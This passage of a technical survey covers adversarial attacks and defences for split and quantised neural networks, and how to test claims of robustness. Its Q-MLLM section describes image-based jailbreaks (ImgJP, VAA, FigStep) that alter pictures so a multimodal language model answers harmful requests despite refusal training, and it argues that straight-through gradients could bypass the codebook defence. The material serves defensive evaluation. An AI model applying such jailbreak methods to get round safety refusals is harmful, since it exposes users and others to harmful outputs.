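*ROPUST* describes an attack that replaces the transpose of U with the recovered matrix, U′, on the backward pass. An attacker could instead differentiate the whole function |U′x|². If U′ reproduced the device's outputs for all real inputs, this would give the device's exact derivative, even if the entries of U′ were very different from those of U. The simulated attack may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a matrix recovered from a real device.

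## Defences with a discrete split or voting sub-models

The defences in this section are meant to withstand an attacker who can read the whole network, whereas those in the previous section rely on keeping part of it hidden. One approach restricts z to a fixed set of values, so a small change to the input may have no effect after the split point. Another divides the input among many small networks and takes a vote, so each changed input value reaches only one network.

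### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation uses a codebook, a fixed list of K vectors that the designer learns during training. For each vector h that the head produces, the quantiser passes on the nearest codebook entry in place of h:

q(h) = eₖ, where k is the entry that minimises ‖h − eₖ‖.

The entries divide the space of possible vectors into cells, and every vector in a cell produces the same output. As with rounding, the derivative is zero inside a cell and undefined at the border between two cells. The borders take up no volume, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

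Like rounding, a codebook removes the gradient and moves the boundary between classes. An attacker with a differentiable stand-in has to deal only with the moved boundary.

To see the difference, suppose the small network's codebook has two entries for z. The first is (1, 1), which the tail scores at 0.5 (class A). For the input (0.6, 0.4), z is (0.8, 1.0), so the quantiser picks the first entry. The next table shows the effect of three choices for the second entry.

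| Second entry | Its score | Border between the cells | Budget that flips the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | −0.3, class B | z₁ = 0.6 | 0.067 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5, class B | z₁ = 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (−0.4, 1) | −0.9, class B | z₁ = 0.3 | 0.167 |

Without a codebook, the class flips at a budget of 0.1. For this input, the first codebook makes the network easier to fool, the second makes no difference, and the third makes it harder to fool. Plain PGD fails against all three, but an attack using the straight-through gradient flips the class in each case once the budget is large enough for a flip to be possible.

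Like the attacker, the designer needs a stand-in for the gradient to train the layers before the codebook. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes the usual solution for tokenisers, which turn a picture into a list of codebook entries. The encoder and codebook are trained together with straight-through updates. An attacker with the training code may therefore already have a stand-in.

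Some attacks don't need to cross the codebook. The same paper tested attacks that used only the tokeniser and no labels. In most cases they were nearly as effective as attacks on the complete classifier with labels, though slightly weaker at small budgets. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) cites work on attacks that push the encoder's output before quantisation as far as possible from its original position. It adds that researchers have barely studied the quantisation step itself.

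### Q-MLLM

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model reads together with the user's text. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can alter the picture so that the model answers anyway. To prevent this, *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts two codebooks between the image encoder and the language model.

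The encoder produces 576 vectors for patches of the picture and one summary vector for the whole picture. The patch codebook has 16,000 entries, and the language model receives the chosen entries instead of the original patch vectors. The summary codebook has 128 entries and is used to filter out harmful pictures. To set up the filter, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 pictures from each harmful category and 500 harmless ones through the encoder. They marked an entry as harmful if more than 60% of the pictures assigned to it came from a single harmful category. The system refuses any picture whose summary vector is assigned to a marked entry.

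The table shows the defence success rate, which is the share of attempts that did not produce a harmful answer. LLaVA-1.5 is an ordinary model with a similar design. ETA, the strongest competing defence on average, checks answers after the model has written them.

| Test | Needs gradients | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with ETA | Q-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, ε = 8/255 | Yes | 58.5% | 96.1% | 100% |
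| ImgJP, ε = 16/255 | Yes | 54.4% | 95.6% | 100% |
| ImgJP, no limit | Yes | 26.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
| VAA, no limit | Yes | 50.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | No | 43.0% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | No | 64.8% | 84.1% | 96.5% |
| Average | | 49.5% | 92.1% | 98.4% |

VAA used 40 requests, so 97.5% means one failure. The model also answered that request without a picture, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model rather than the codebooks.

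Four of the six results in the average come from attacks that follow a gradient. Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker has all the weights and gradients, so their threat model includes an attacker with a stand-in for the codebook. However, they report no attack that used a straight-through gradient or a trained stand-in. They say one main reason the defence works is that the quantiser stops the attack's gradient. Yet they used an approximate gradient through the codebooks during training, so they already had a stand-in to test.

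### Loss curves that stop falling

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the loss of the ImgJP attack over 2,000 steps for one harmful request. A lower loss brings the attacker closer to a harmful answer. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell steadily and was below 50 after 500 steps. On Q-MLLM, with the same step size of 1/255, it fell for about 250 steps and then levelled off. Steps of 4/255 produced larger changes in the loss, which levelled off after about 500 steps, while steps of 0.5/255 had little effect.

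A level curve is weak evidence of robustness, as the rounding example showed. The early fall is also hard to explain, because a gradient of exactly zero would have kept the curve level from the start. Some signal must have reached the picture, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain its source. If their code kept the approximate gradient from training, the attack was partly a straight-through attack, which would make the result more impressive, but their description of the blocked gradient suggests it did not.

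The argument that small steps cannot move a vector out of its cell holds for a single step, but steps in the same direction add up. At 0.5/255 per step, 2,000 steps in one direction would cover the full brightness range almost four times. The vectors can stay in their cells only if the attack has no consistent direction to follow, or if it settles on one that does not help.

The two tests without gradients give better evidence that the codebooks change the model's behaviour. FigStep writes the harmful request into the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures of harmful content. Q-MLLM did much better than LLaVA-1.5 on both, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantisation blurs the harmful content. But these pictures are not small perturbations of harmless ones, so the results do not measure how far the codebooks moved the boundary for a perturbation attack.

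The evidence for the filter has a similar gap. The filter refused 75.9% of harmful pictures on average and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. But the harmful pictures were unaltered, so the tests did not cover pictures altered to avoid the marked entries.

Zhao and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness against gradient-free methods such as Square Attack. They expect such attacks to be difficult, partly because an attacker has only 16,000 patch entries to work with. But that limit applies to each patch, so 576 patches allow 16,000⁵⁷⁶ combinations, although the encoder may not be able to produce all of them.

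Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, had already found a continuous approximation of a similar image tokeniser. The 98.4% therefore applies only to the attacks in the table and may be much too high for an attacker who adapts to the codebooks.

Q-MLLM's defence does little harm to ordinary use. It did better than LLaVA-1.5 on a set of science questions (66.2% compared with 61.2%) and slightly worse on three tests of whether a model describes objects that are not in the picture (78% to 80% compared with 82% to 84%). At 16-bit precision, an average answer took 1.18 seconds instead of 1.13.

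### An earlier patch-based defence

The D3 defence (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018, *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*) cuts each picture into overlapping patches and rebuilds every patch from four or five entries in fixed dictionaries of clean patches. Choosing the entries is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it.

Unlike the Q-MLLM tests, these tests included a straight-through attack, the simplest form of BPDA. On ImageNet, accuracy was 58.7% to 64.4% under DeepFool, an iterative gradient attack, when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when the attacker knew the defence and passed the gradient straight through it.

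Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then randomised the choice of dictionary entries, which raised accuracy under DeepFool to 34.3% in the most robust setting. They do not report averaging the gradient over the random choices, as Athalye and colleagues had done against other randomised defences, so the 34.3% may also overstate the protection.

They also measured the effect on the picture separately from the effect on the gradient, by counting the patches that came out the same for a clean picture and its altered version. In one setting, 88% matched. A smaller dictionary generally increased robustness, because its entries were further apart, but it also removed more detail. With randomisation, reducing the dictionary from 40,000 entries to 10,000 and the entries per patch from five to four raised accuracy under DeepFool from 27.5% to 34.3%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 70.8% to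 68.2%. The same count for Q-MLLM, using perturbations designed to change as many entries as possible, would give a better idea of how its patch codebook affects small changes.

### Voting over separate features

A designer can obtain a mathematical guarantee of robustness by splitting the input instead of the layers. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) proposes *feature partition aggregation*, in which many sub-models each receive a separate set of input features, such as pixels, sensor readings or table columns. No two sub-models share a feature. Each sub-model predicts a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer.

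On images, the best results came from spreading each sub-model's pixels evenly across the picture. With 25 sub-models, the first receives pixels 1, 26, 51 and so on, and the second receives pixels 2, 27, 52 and so on. In each sub-model's input, all the pixels it does not receive are set to zero. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a spread-out selection reveals more of the picture than a block of the same size.

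The guarantee follows from counting votes:

1. Each feature goes to exactly one sub-model, so changing one feature can alter at most one vote.
2. Changing r features can therefore alter at most r votes.
3. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two.
4. The answer is safe as long as the winner stays ahead after r such changes.

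Suppose that 18 sub-models vote for "cat" and 5 for "dog". After six altered votes the count is 12 to 11, and the answer is still "cat". After seven it is 11 to 12, and the answer becomes "dog". The answer therefore survives any six changed features but may fail at seven. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of changes that the answer is certain to survive is

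r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. A third class with fewer votes than the runner-up is no easier for an attacker to promote, so the formula needs only the top two.

The formula contains no gradient, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker has every weight, differentiates every sub-model and tries unlimited perturbations. Changing six features still cannot alter seven votes, however much each feature changes, so the guarantee does not depend on ε.

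Changing seven features can make the defence fail only if each feature goes to a different sub-model that votes for "cat" and each change turns that sub-model's vote to "dog". If all seven features go to the same sub-model, the changes can alter only one vote.

The guarantee protects the answer whether it is right or wrong, so Hammoudeh and Lowd count only correct answers when they report certified results.

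### Certified results and lost accuracy

The next table gives the median number of changes that were certain not to make the ensemble's prediction wrong. A median of 13 means that at least half of the test pictures were classified correctly and would still be after any 13 pixels were changed. For the two data sets at the bottom, a predicted temperature counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a predicted house price if it is within 15%.

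| Data set | Features | Sub-models | Accuracy of one ordinary model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 95.4% | 62.4% | 13 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 60 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 92.6% | 76.1% | 4 |
| House prices | 352 | 21 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 inputs falls by 33 percentage points. Each of the 115 sub-models receives only about nine of the 1,024 pixels, and none can use a relationship between pixels that went to different sub-models.

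Using fewer sub-models preserves more accuracy but limits the guarantee, because five voters can never survive more than two altered votes. Too many sub-models also weaken it, because each has so little information that its votes become unreliable. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd found:

| Sub-models | Accuracy | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 55 | 70.3% | 11 |
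| 115 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 200 | 56.4% | 9 |
| 250 | 53.5% | 5 |

The image results use a second round of voting, in which every sub-model chooses between the top two classes. This makes use of votes that would otherwise go to classes with no chance of winning. On CIFAR-10, the second round raised the best median from 11 to 13 without retraining.

The main alternative, randomised ablation, hides most of the features at random, repeats this up to 100,000 times for each input and takes a vote. Its best median certified robustness on CIFAR-10 was 10 pixels, at 64.7% accuracy, while feature partitioning reached the same median at 75.0% accuracy. Feature partitioning also took about 7 milliseconds to certify an image, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation. Its guarantee is certain because it comes from a direct count of the votes, whereas randomised ablation's holds only with high probability.

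Feature partitioning also protects against adversarial patches. With 180 sub-models, it correctly classified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a guarantee against changes to any 24 pixels, whatever shape they form and wherever they are. Defences designed for patches can do better if the designer knows the patch's shape. One such defence certified 72.7% of pictures for the most favourable 24-pixel rectangle and none for the least favourable.

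### Changes the vote count does not cover

The guarantee holds only when an attack changes a limited number of features, but most of the attacks in the earlier sections can change every feature slightly. Altering every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1/255 is invisible to a person, yet it changes all 1,024 features and reaches all 115 sub-models, so the vote count gives no protection. The sub-models are ordinary networks that are not trained to resist such perturbations. A designer who expects PGD-style attacks on whole pictures needs a different defence.

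The guarantee suits systems whose inputs come from separate sources. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network, where an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. The guarantee covers both, because sub-models that never receive those readings are unaffected by them. It assumes that the training labels are correct, since all the sub-models learn from the same labels.

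The same reasoning applies to vertical federated learning. In the attacks described earlier, a single party could often dictate the answer because one tail combined all the representations. If each party instead supplied the features for one sub-model, a dishonest party could alter only one vote. In the 18-to-5 example, six parties could not change the answer even by cooperating. A party whose features go to several sub-models controls that many votes, so an attacker may need fewer parties than the number of features in the guarantee.

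The features must also stay separate until the vote. If the system resizes or compresses the whole picture before dividing it, a single changed pixel may alter the inputs of several sub-models. The same happens if all the sub-models share a head. A designer could instead divide z among several tails and count their votes in the same way. This would protect against an attacker on the link who changes a few numbers in z, but not against one who alters the original picture or replaces all of z.

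### Newer work on partitioned votes

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) traces attacks on ensembles that vote over random groups of features, which may overlap. An attacker can change a group's vote only if the group contains an altered feature, so a successful attack tends to make the altered features look important to the new answer. The paper proves a lower limit on how many altered features appear among those its explanation method ranks highest. An operator could use this ranking to choose which inputs to inspect.

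*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with attackers who change training labels. Some sub-models can withstand several label changes, but plain vote counting treats one change as enough to alter any vote. The paper calculates how many changes each sub-model can withstand, which gives much stronger guarantees, and finds that a few robust sub-models can do better than many weak ones.

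A similar calculation for input features could reduce the loss of accuracy. In the 18-to-5 example, suppose the designer could prove that no single changed feature can alter any sub-model's vote. Altering one vote would then take at least two changes and altering seven would take at least 14, so the answer would stay the same after any 13 changes instead of any six. The designer could then use fewer sub-models and give each one more of the picture. The paper's guarantees cover only changed labels, and its exact calculation applies to sufficiently wide networks, so this improvement has not yet been shown for altered inputs.

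## How to test a claim that partitioning gives robustness

Hammoudeh and Lowd can prove their guarantee by counting votes. Most other claims about partitioning rest on attacks that failed, and an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack might fool the network on more images. A good test also shows that its attacks succeed against a network with the same obstacles and a known weakness.

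### Stating what the attacker holds and sees

Nobody can refute the claim without a written description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a split network, the description should state which layers the attacker holds, whether they can read or change z, what the service returns and how often, and whether they receive gradients during training. It should also give the attacker's budget and its units, particularly for changes to z.

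Athalye and colleagues argue that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. A claim about an attacker who holds the head and never sees the model's output is narrower, and the tester should say so. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

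Carlini and colleagues allow a designer to keep something secret only if the designer can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Pelta's hidden layers seem to fail both conditions, because replacing them means retraining and the TEE's outputs can reveal them. The optical matrix is easier to replace, but an attacker could measure it if it is small.

### Comparing the split network with the original

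The tester next runs the same clean images through the split network and the original. If the outputs agree apart from tiny numerical differences, the split alone has not made the network more robust. If they differ, the tester should report both networks' accuracy on these images, because the partition may have made the network worse at its ordinary task.

Both halves must be in evaluation mode. Some layers behave differently during training, and Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) warn in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a model left in training mode by mistake can act like a randomised one. When the halves run on separate machines, it is easy to switch only one of them to evaluation mode.

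*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports a related mistake in a published test. The test's code did not freeze the batch normalisation layers, so the network changed during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

### Removing the block, then restoring it

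A tester who owns every part of the network can load both halves into ordinary software, remove the rounding step or shield, and run PGD with the true gradient, which the attacker cannot do. If this attack fails, either it is faulty or the robustness comes from something other than the partition, such as adversarial training. If it succeeds, its result is the baseline for judging how much robustness comes from blocking the gradient.

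Sometimes the network does not work without the block because the designer trained the two together. The tester can then weaken the block, for example by storing z in eight bits instead of two, and check that the attack becomes more successful.

The tester then restores the block and tries every kind of attack that the attacker's position allows: stand-in gradients, queries, transfer from a surrogate, and attacks made from the head or tail alone. The published Q-MLLM tests don't include an attack with stand-in gradients. Running several versions of PGD adds little, since they tend to fail for the same reason.

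Two compression models in *Keep It Real* show why testing with one kind of gradient is not enough. Both compress and rebuild each image before a ResNet-50 classifies it. In the setting used here, CRDR also fills in realistic detail. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step attack at ε = 4/255.

| Compression model | No attack | True gradient | Identity as stand-in | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
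| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

With Hyperprior, replacing the true gradient with random noise in a 400-step attack gave almost the same accuracy, so the true gradient was useless. This control takes little work to run. With CRDR, the true gradient was the best of the three, so a tester who used only stand-ins would have overestimated CRDR's robustness.

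Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). They can therefore refute a claim of 80% robust accuracy but usually not one of 40%.

### Raising steps, restarts and budget

Ten attack steps were too few to measure CRDR's robustness. In a longer test on 5,000 images, its accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. Accuracy fell by almost half between 10 and 400 steps, but by less than one point between 200 and 400. Accuracy with JPEG compression was 0.3% under the same 400-step attack, so part of CRDR's advantage may be real.

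Carlini and colleagues recommend this doubling test for any attack. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while some query attacks need more than 100,000 queries. They also suggest at least ten random starting points. If the system rounds z, the tester should also try larger step sizes.

Testers should raise the attack's budget, the most it can change each pixel, until it fools the network on every image. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy above chance at that budget means the attack is not working.

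*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness results are particularly sensitive to attack settings and details of the code. A reader cannot judge a robust accuracy figure without knowing the attack's number of steps, step size and number of restarts.

### Planting an adversarial input

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a direct check on the attack. It alters the network so that an adversarial input certainly exists, then measures how often the attack finds one. For each test image, the tester:

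1. draws random altered images, some well inside the budget and some at its edge;
2. runs them through every layer except the last;
3. trains a new last layer to put the inner images and the original in one class and the edge images in another, skipping the image if the two groups cannot be separated perfectly;
4. runs the attack on this two-class network, starting from the original image.

Every edge image is a known adversarial input within the budget, so an attack that often fails to find one is too weak to support a claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues required success on at least 95% of images, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short of that. In the test with the batch normalisation mistake, the attack succeeded on 4% of images.

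This check suits split networks because the head, the block and most of the tail stay in place. It also works for attacks that use queries or surrogates. The tester must replace the last layer, or adapt the method if the system ends in something else, such as a vote.

Random search with a similar number of tries should do much worse than the attack. If it doesn't, the planted inputs were too easy to find. Passing the check doesn't prove that the test is sound. One attack passed because its code was correct, but its user had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones. As a result, when the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error.

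### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest gradient masking. They assume that the attacker has the gradient, so most of these results are weaker evidence of masking when the attacker cannot reach part of the network.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious if the attacker has the gradient | If the attacker truly lacks the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Many small steps can reach any point that one large step can, so the iterative attack is probably stuck | The extra steps may be following errors in the surrogate |
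| Query attacks beat gradient attacks | An attacker with the gradient can also send queries | This is normal, because queries measure the real network and a surrogate only resembles it |
| An unlimited budget does not give total success | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | The attack is poor, but the attacker may not have a better gradient |
| Random search finds failures that gradients miss | A useful gradient should find failures much faster than guessing | The failures are real, and anyone who can see the answers can find them |

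For the last column, the first three signs cannot distinguish masking from a real gain in robustness. Masking means that adversarial inputs exist but the gradient does not lead to them. In a system with a concealed part, the designer may admit that such inputs exist and claim only that the attacker cannot find them. To refute that claim, the tester needs a successful attack that uses only what the attacker has.

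If the attacker can see the network's answers, the tester can use random search to test the claim that partitioning gives robustness. If the attacker cannot see them, the tester should count how often a single random perturbation works, because this attacker could not tell which of 100,000 perturbations was best.

Testers can judge how much a system depends on concealment by comparing its robust accuracy when they attack with the full gradient to its robust accuracy under the best attack available to the real attacker. In the Pelta tests, nearly all of the larger transformer's robustness to PGD came from the shield, so that robustness lasts only as long as the attacker has no good substitute for the hidden layers.

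The signs of gradient masking are useful when the attacker has the gradient. They could have alerted the designers of thermometer encoding to the problem before BPDA broke it. Perturbations transferred from another network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own gradient attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

An attack's success rate should also rise with its perturbation budget, ε. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked classifiers for marks on ballot papers, found that APGD's results against one network did not change steadily with ε. On other networks, the gradient was exactly zero. These models were often so confident that the calculations reached the limits of numerical precision, and a modified loss function solved the problem. A split network can therefore have a zero gradient for reasons unrelated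 to the split.

### A differentiable front end that misled standard attacks

Boytsov and colleagues found severe gradient masking in a network with no rounding, hidden part or other obvious obstacle. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the image past the layers and usually helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on attacked images, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of about one millionth. A split system with a small trained module on the device and a frozen network behind it would have the same form.

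The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. PGD took 50 steps from each of five starting points. In the last two rows, the system picks one of three networks at random every time it runs, and the AutoAttack column also includes Square Attack.

| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | – |
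| ResNet-18, front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, front end | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ResNet-18s, front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 3% |
| Three vision transformers, front ends | 96% | 96% | 74% | 81% | 1% |

Square Attack, which is part of the standard AutoAttack suite, showed that the single networks were vulnerable. It worked poorly against the random trios, probably because it compares scores before and after each change, and those scores may come from different networks. Random choice alone did not make the networks robust, since plain PGD reduced the accuracy of three ResNet-18s without front ends to 2%. Combining random choice with the front ends hindered both PGD and Square Attack.

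The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1% accuracy, so the trio of transformers appeared slightly more robust. Adding the front end to a classifier already adversarially trained at 2/255 created a stronger false appearance of robustness. AutoAttack left a single such network with 41.0% accuracy and a random trio with 90.8%, but the true figures were at most 15.2% and 18.2%.

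The successful attacks relied on the front end changing the image very little. Boytsov and colleagues ignored the front end on the backward pass and used the classifier's gradient at the image. For the adversarially trained networks, they created perturbations using the classifier alone and then applied them to the complete system.

The budget test would have exposed the masking, because accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by the full brightness range. Checking the gradients for numerical faults would have missed it, since none were infinite or undefined and only 10% to 30% of the values were very small.

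### Adapting the attack to the defence

An automatic attack suite is still a good start. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran their suite, AutoAttack, on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But the suite does not identify which component to bypass.

Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The designers had already tested almost all thirteen with attacks meant to be adaptive. The new attacks used only familiar techniques and were simpler than the designers' own, but no single attack worked on every defence. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

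One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, resembles a discrete split point. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless, and they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it found adversarial inputs only by chance. They plotted the loss and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so they estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. With this estimate, 100 steps reduced the two accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

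Another defence flagged images whose class scores changed unusually under random noise, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. It could detect PGD attacks because PGD makes a network abnormally confident in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, every attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection. A server that inspects z needs the same kind of test, with perturbations that imitate the z of a genuine input.

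Tests of privacy defences have similar faults. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers kept using fixed attacks and settings against defences that change the gradients, and that simple adjustments recovered substantially more private information. A designer who splits a network for privacy should therefore not rely on a fixed attack to test the privacy claim either.

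### Counting each image once

An attacker with several methods can use whichever works on a given image. The tester should therefore count an image as lost if any attack fools the network on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network classifies all 1,000 test images correctly before the attacks:

| Attack | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 120 | 88% |
| Square Attack | 150 | 85% |
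| Transfer from a surrogate | 200 | 80% |
| At least one of the three | 310 | 69% |

At least one of the three attacks succeeds on 310 of the 1,000 images, so robust accuracy is at most 69%. The best single attack alone leaves it at 80%. The tester needs each attack's result on every image to find the 310, because the three attacks' counts add up to 470 and include some images more than once. If the tester had chosen the 1,000 images because the network classified them correctly, and its accuracy on all images was 90%, this limit would be 0.9 × 69%, or about 62%, over all images.

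The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which perturbation worked, either from the system's answers or from a copy of the network. An attacker with neither has to commit to one method, so the 80% figure may be more accurate for that attacker.

The 1,000 images are also only a sample. The standard error is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 72%. With only 200 images, it would be about 63% to 75%. The interval covers the luck of choosing images and not the possibility of a better attack, so the true robust accuracy could be far below it.

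A system with random noise, such as an analogue chip or a radio link, needs a rule for deciding whether an attack has succeeded over repeated runs. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, ten independent runs would produce at least one error on 40% of images without any attack. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem in some tests by counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. Testers can also run unaltered images the same number of times and report both results.

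### Claims and the results that would refute them

| Claim | Strongest attack to run | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the split point protects against altered inputs | PGD on the whole network, with the same images tried at every split point | Robust accuracy does not change |
| Rounding or a codebook stops attacks | BPDA with several stand-ins, plus Square Attack | Robust accuracy falls to the level without the block |
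| Hidden layers stop the device's owner | PGD through layers from a public model, or layers fitted to the TEE's outputs | Robust accuracy falls below the claimed figure |
| A private tail protects a public head | A universal perturbation made from the head, plus PGD through a surrogate tail | Robust accuracy falls below the claimed figure |
| z is harder to attack than the input | PGD on z, with the budget set by how far allowed input changes move each number | The attack on z fools the network on at least as many images |
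| The server detects altered representations | Changes that make z match a genuine input from another class | The tail is wrong, and the detector flags these no more often than genuine messages |
| Choosing sub-models at random stops attacks | BPDA with gradients averaged over the choices | Most images fail in ten runs out of ten |
| A vote survives any r changed features | A search over sets of r features, run through the complete system | One certified answer changes |
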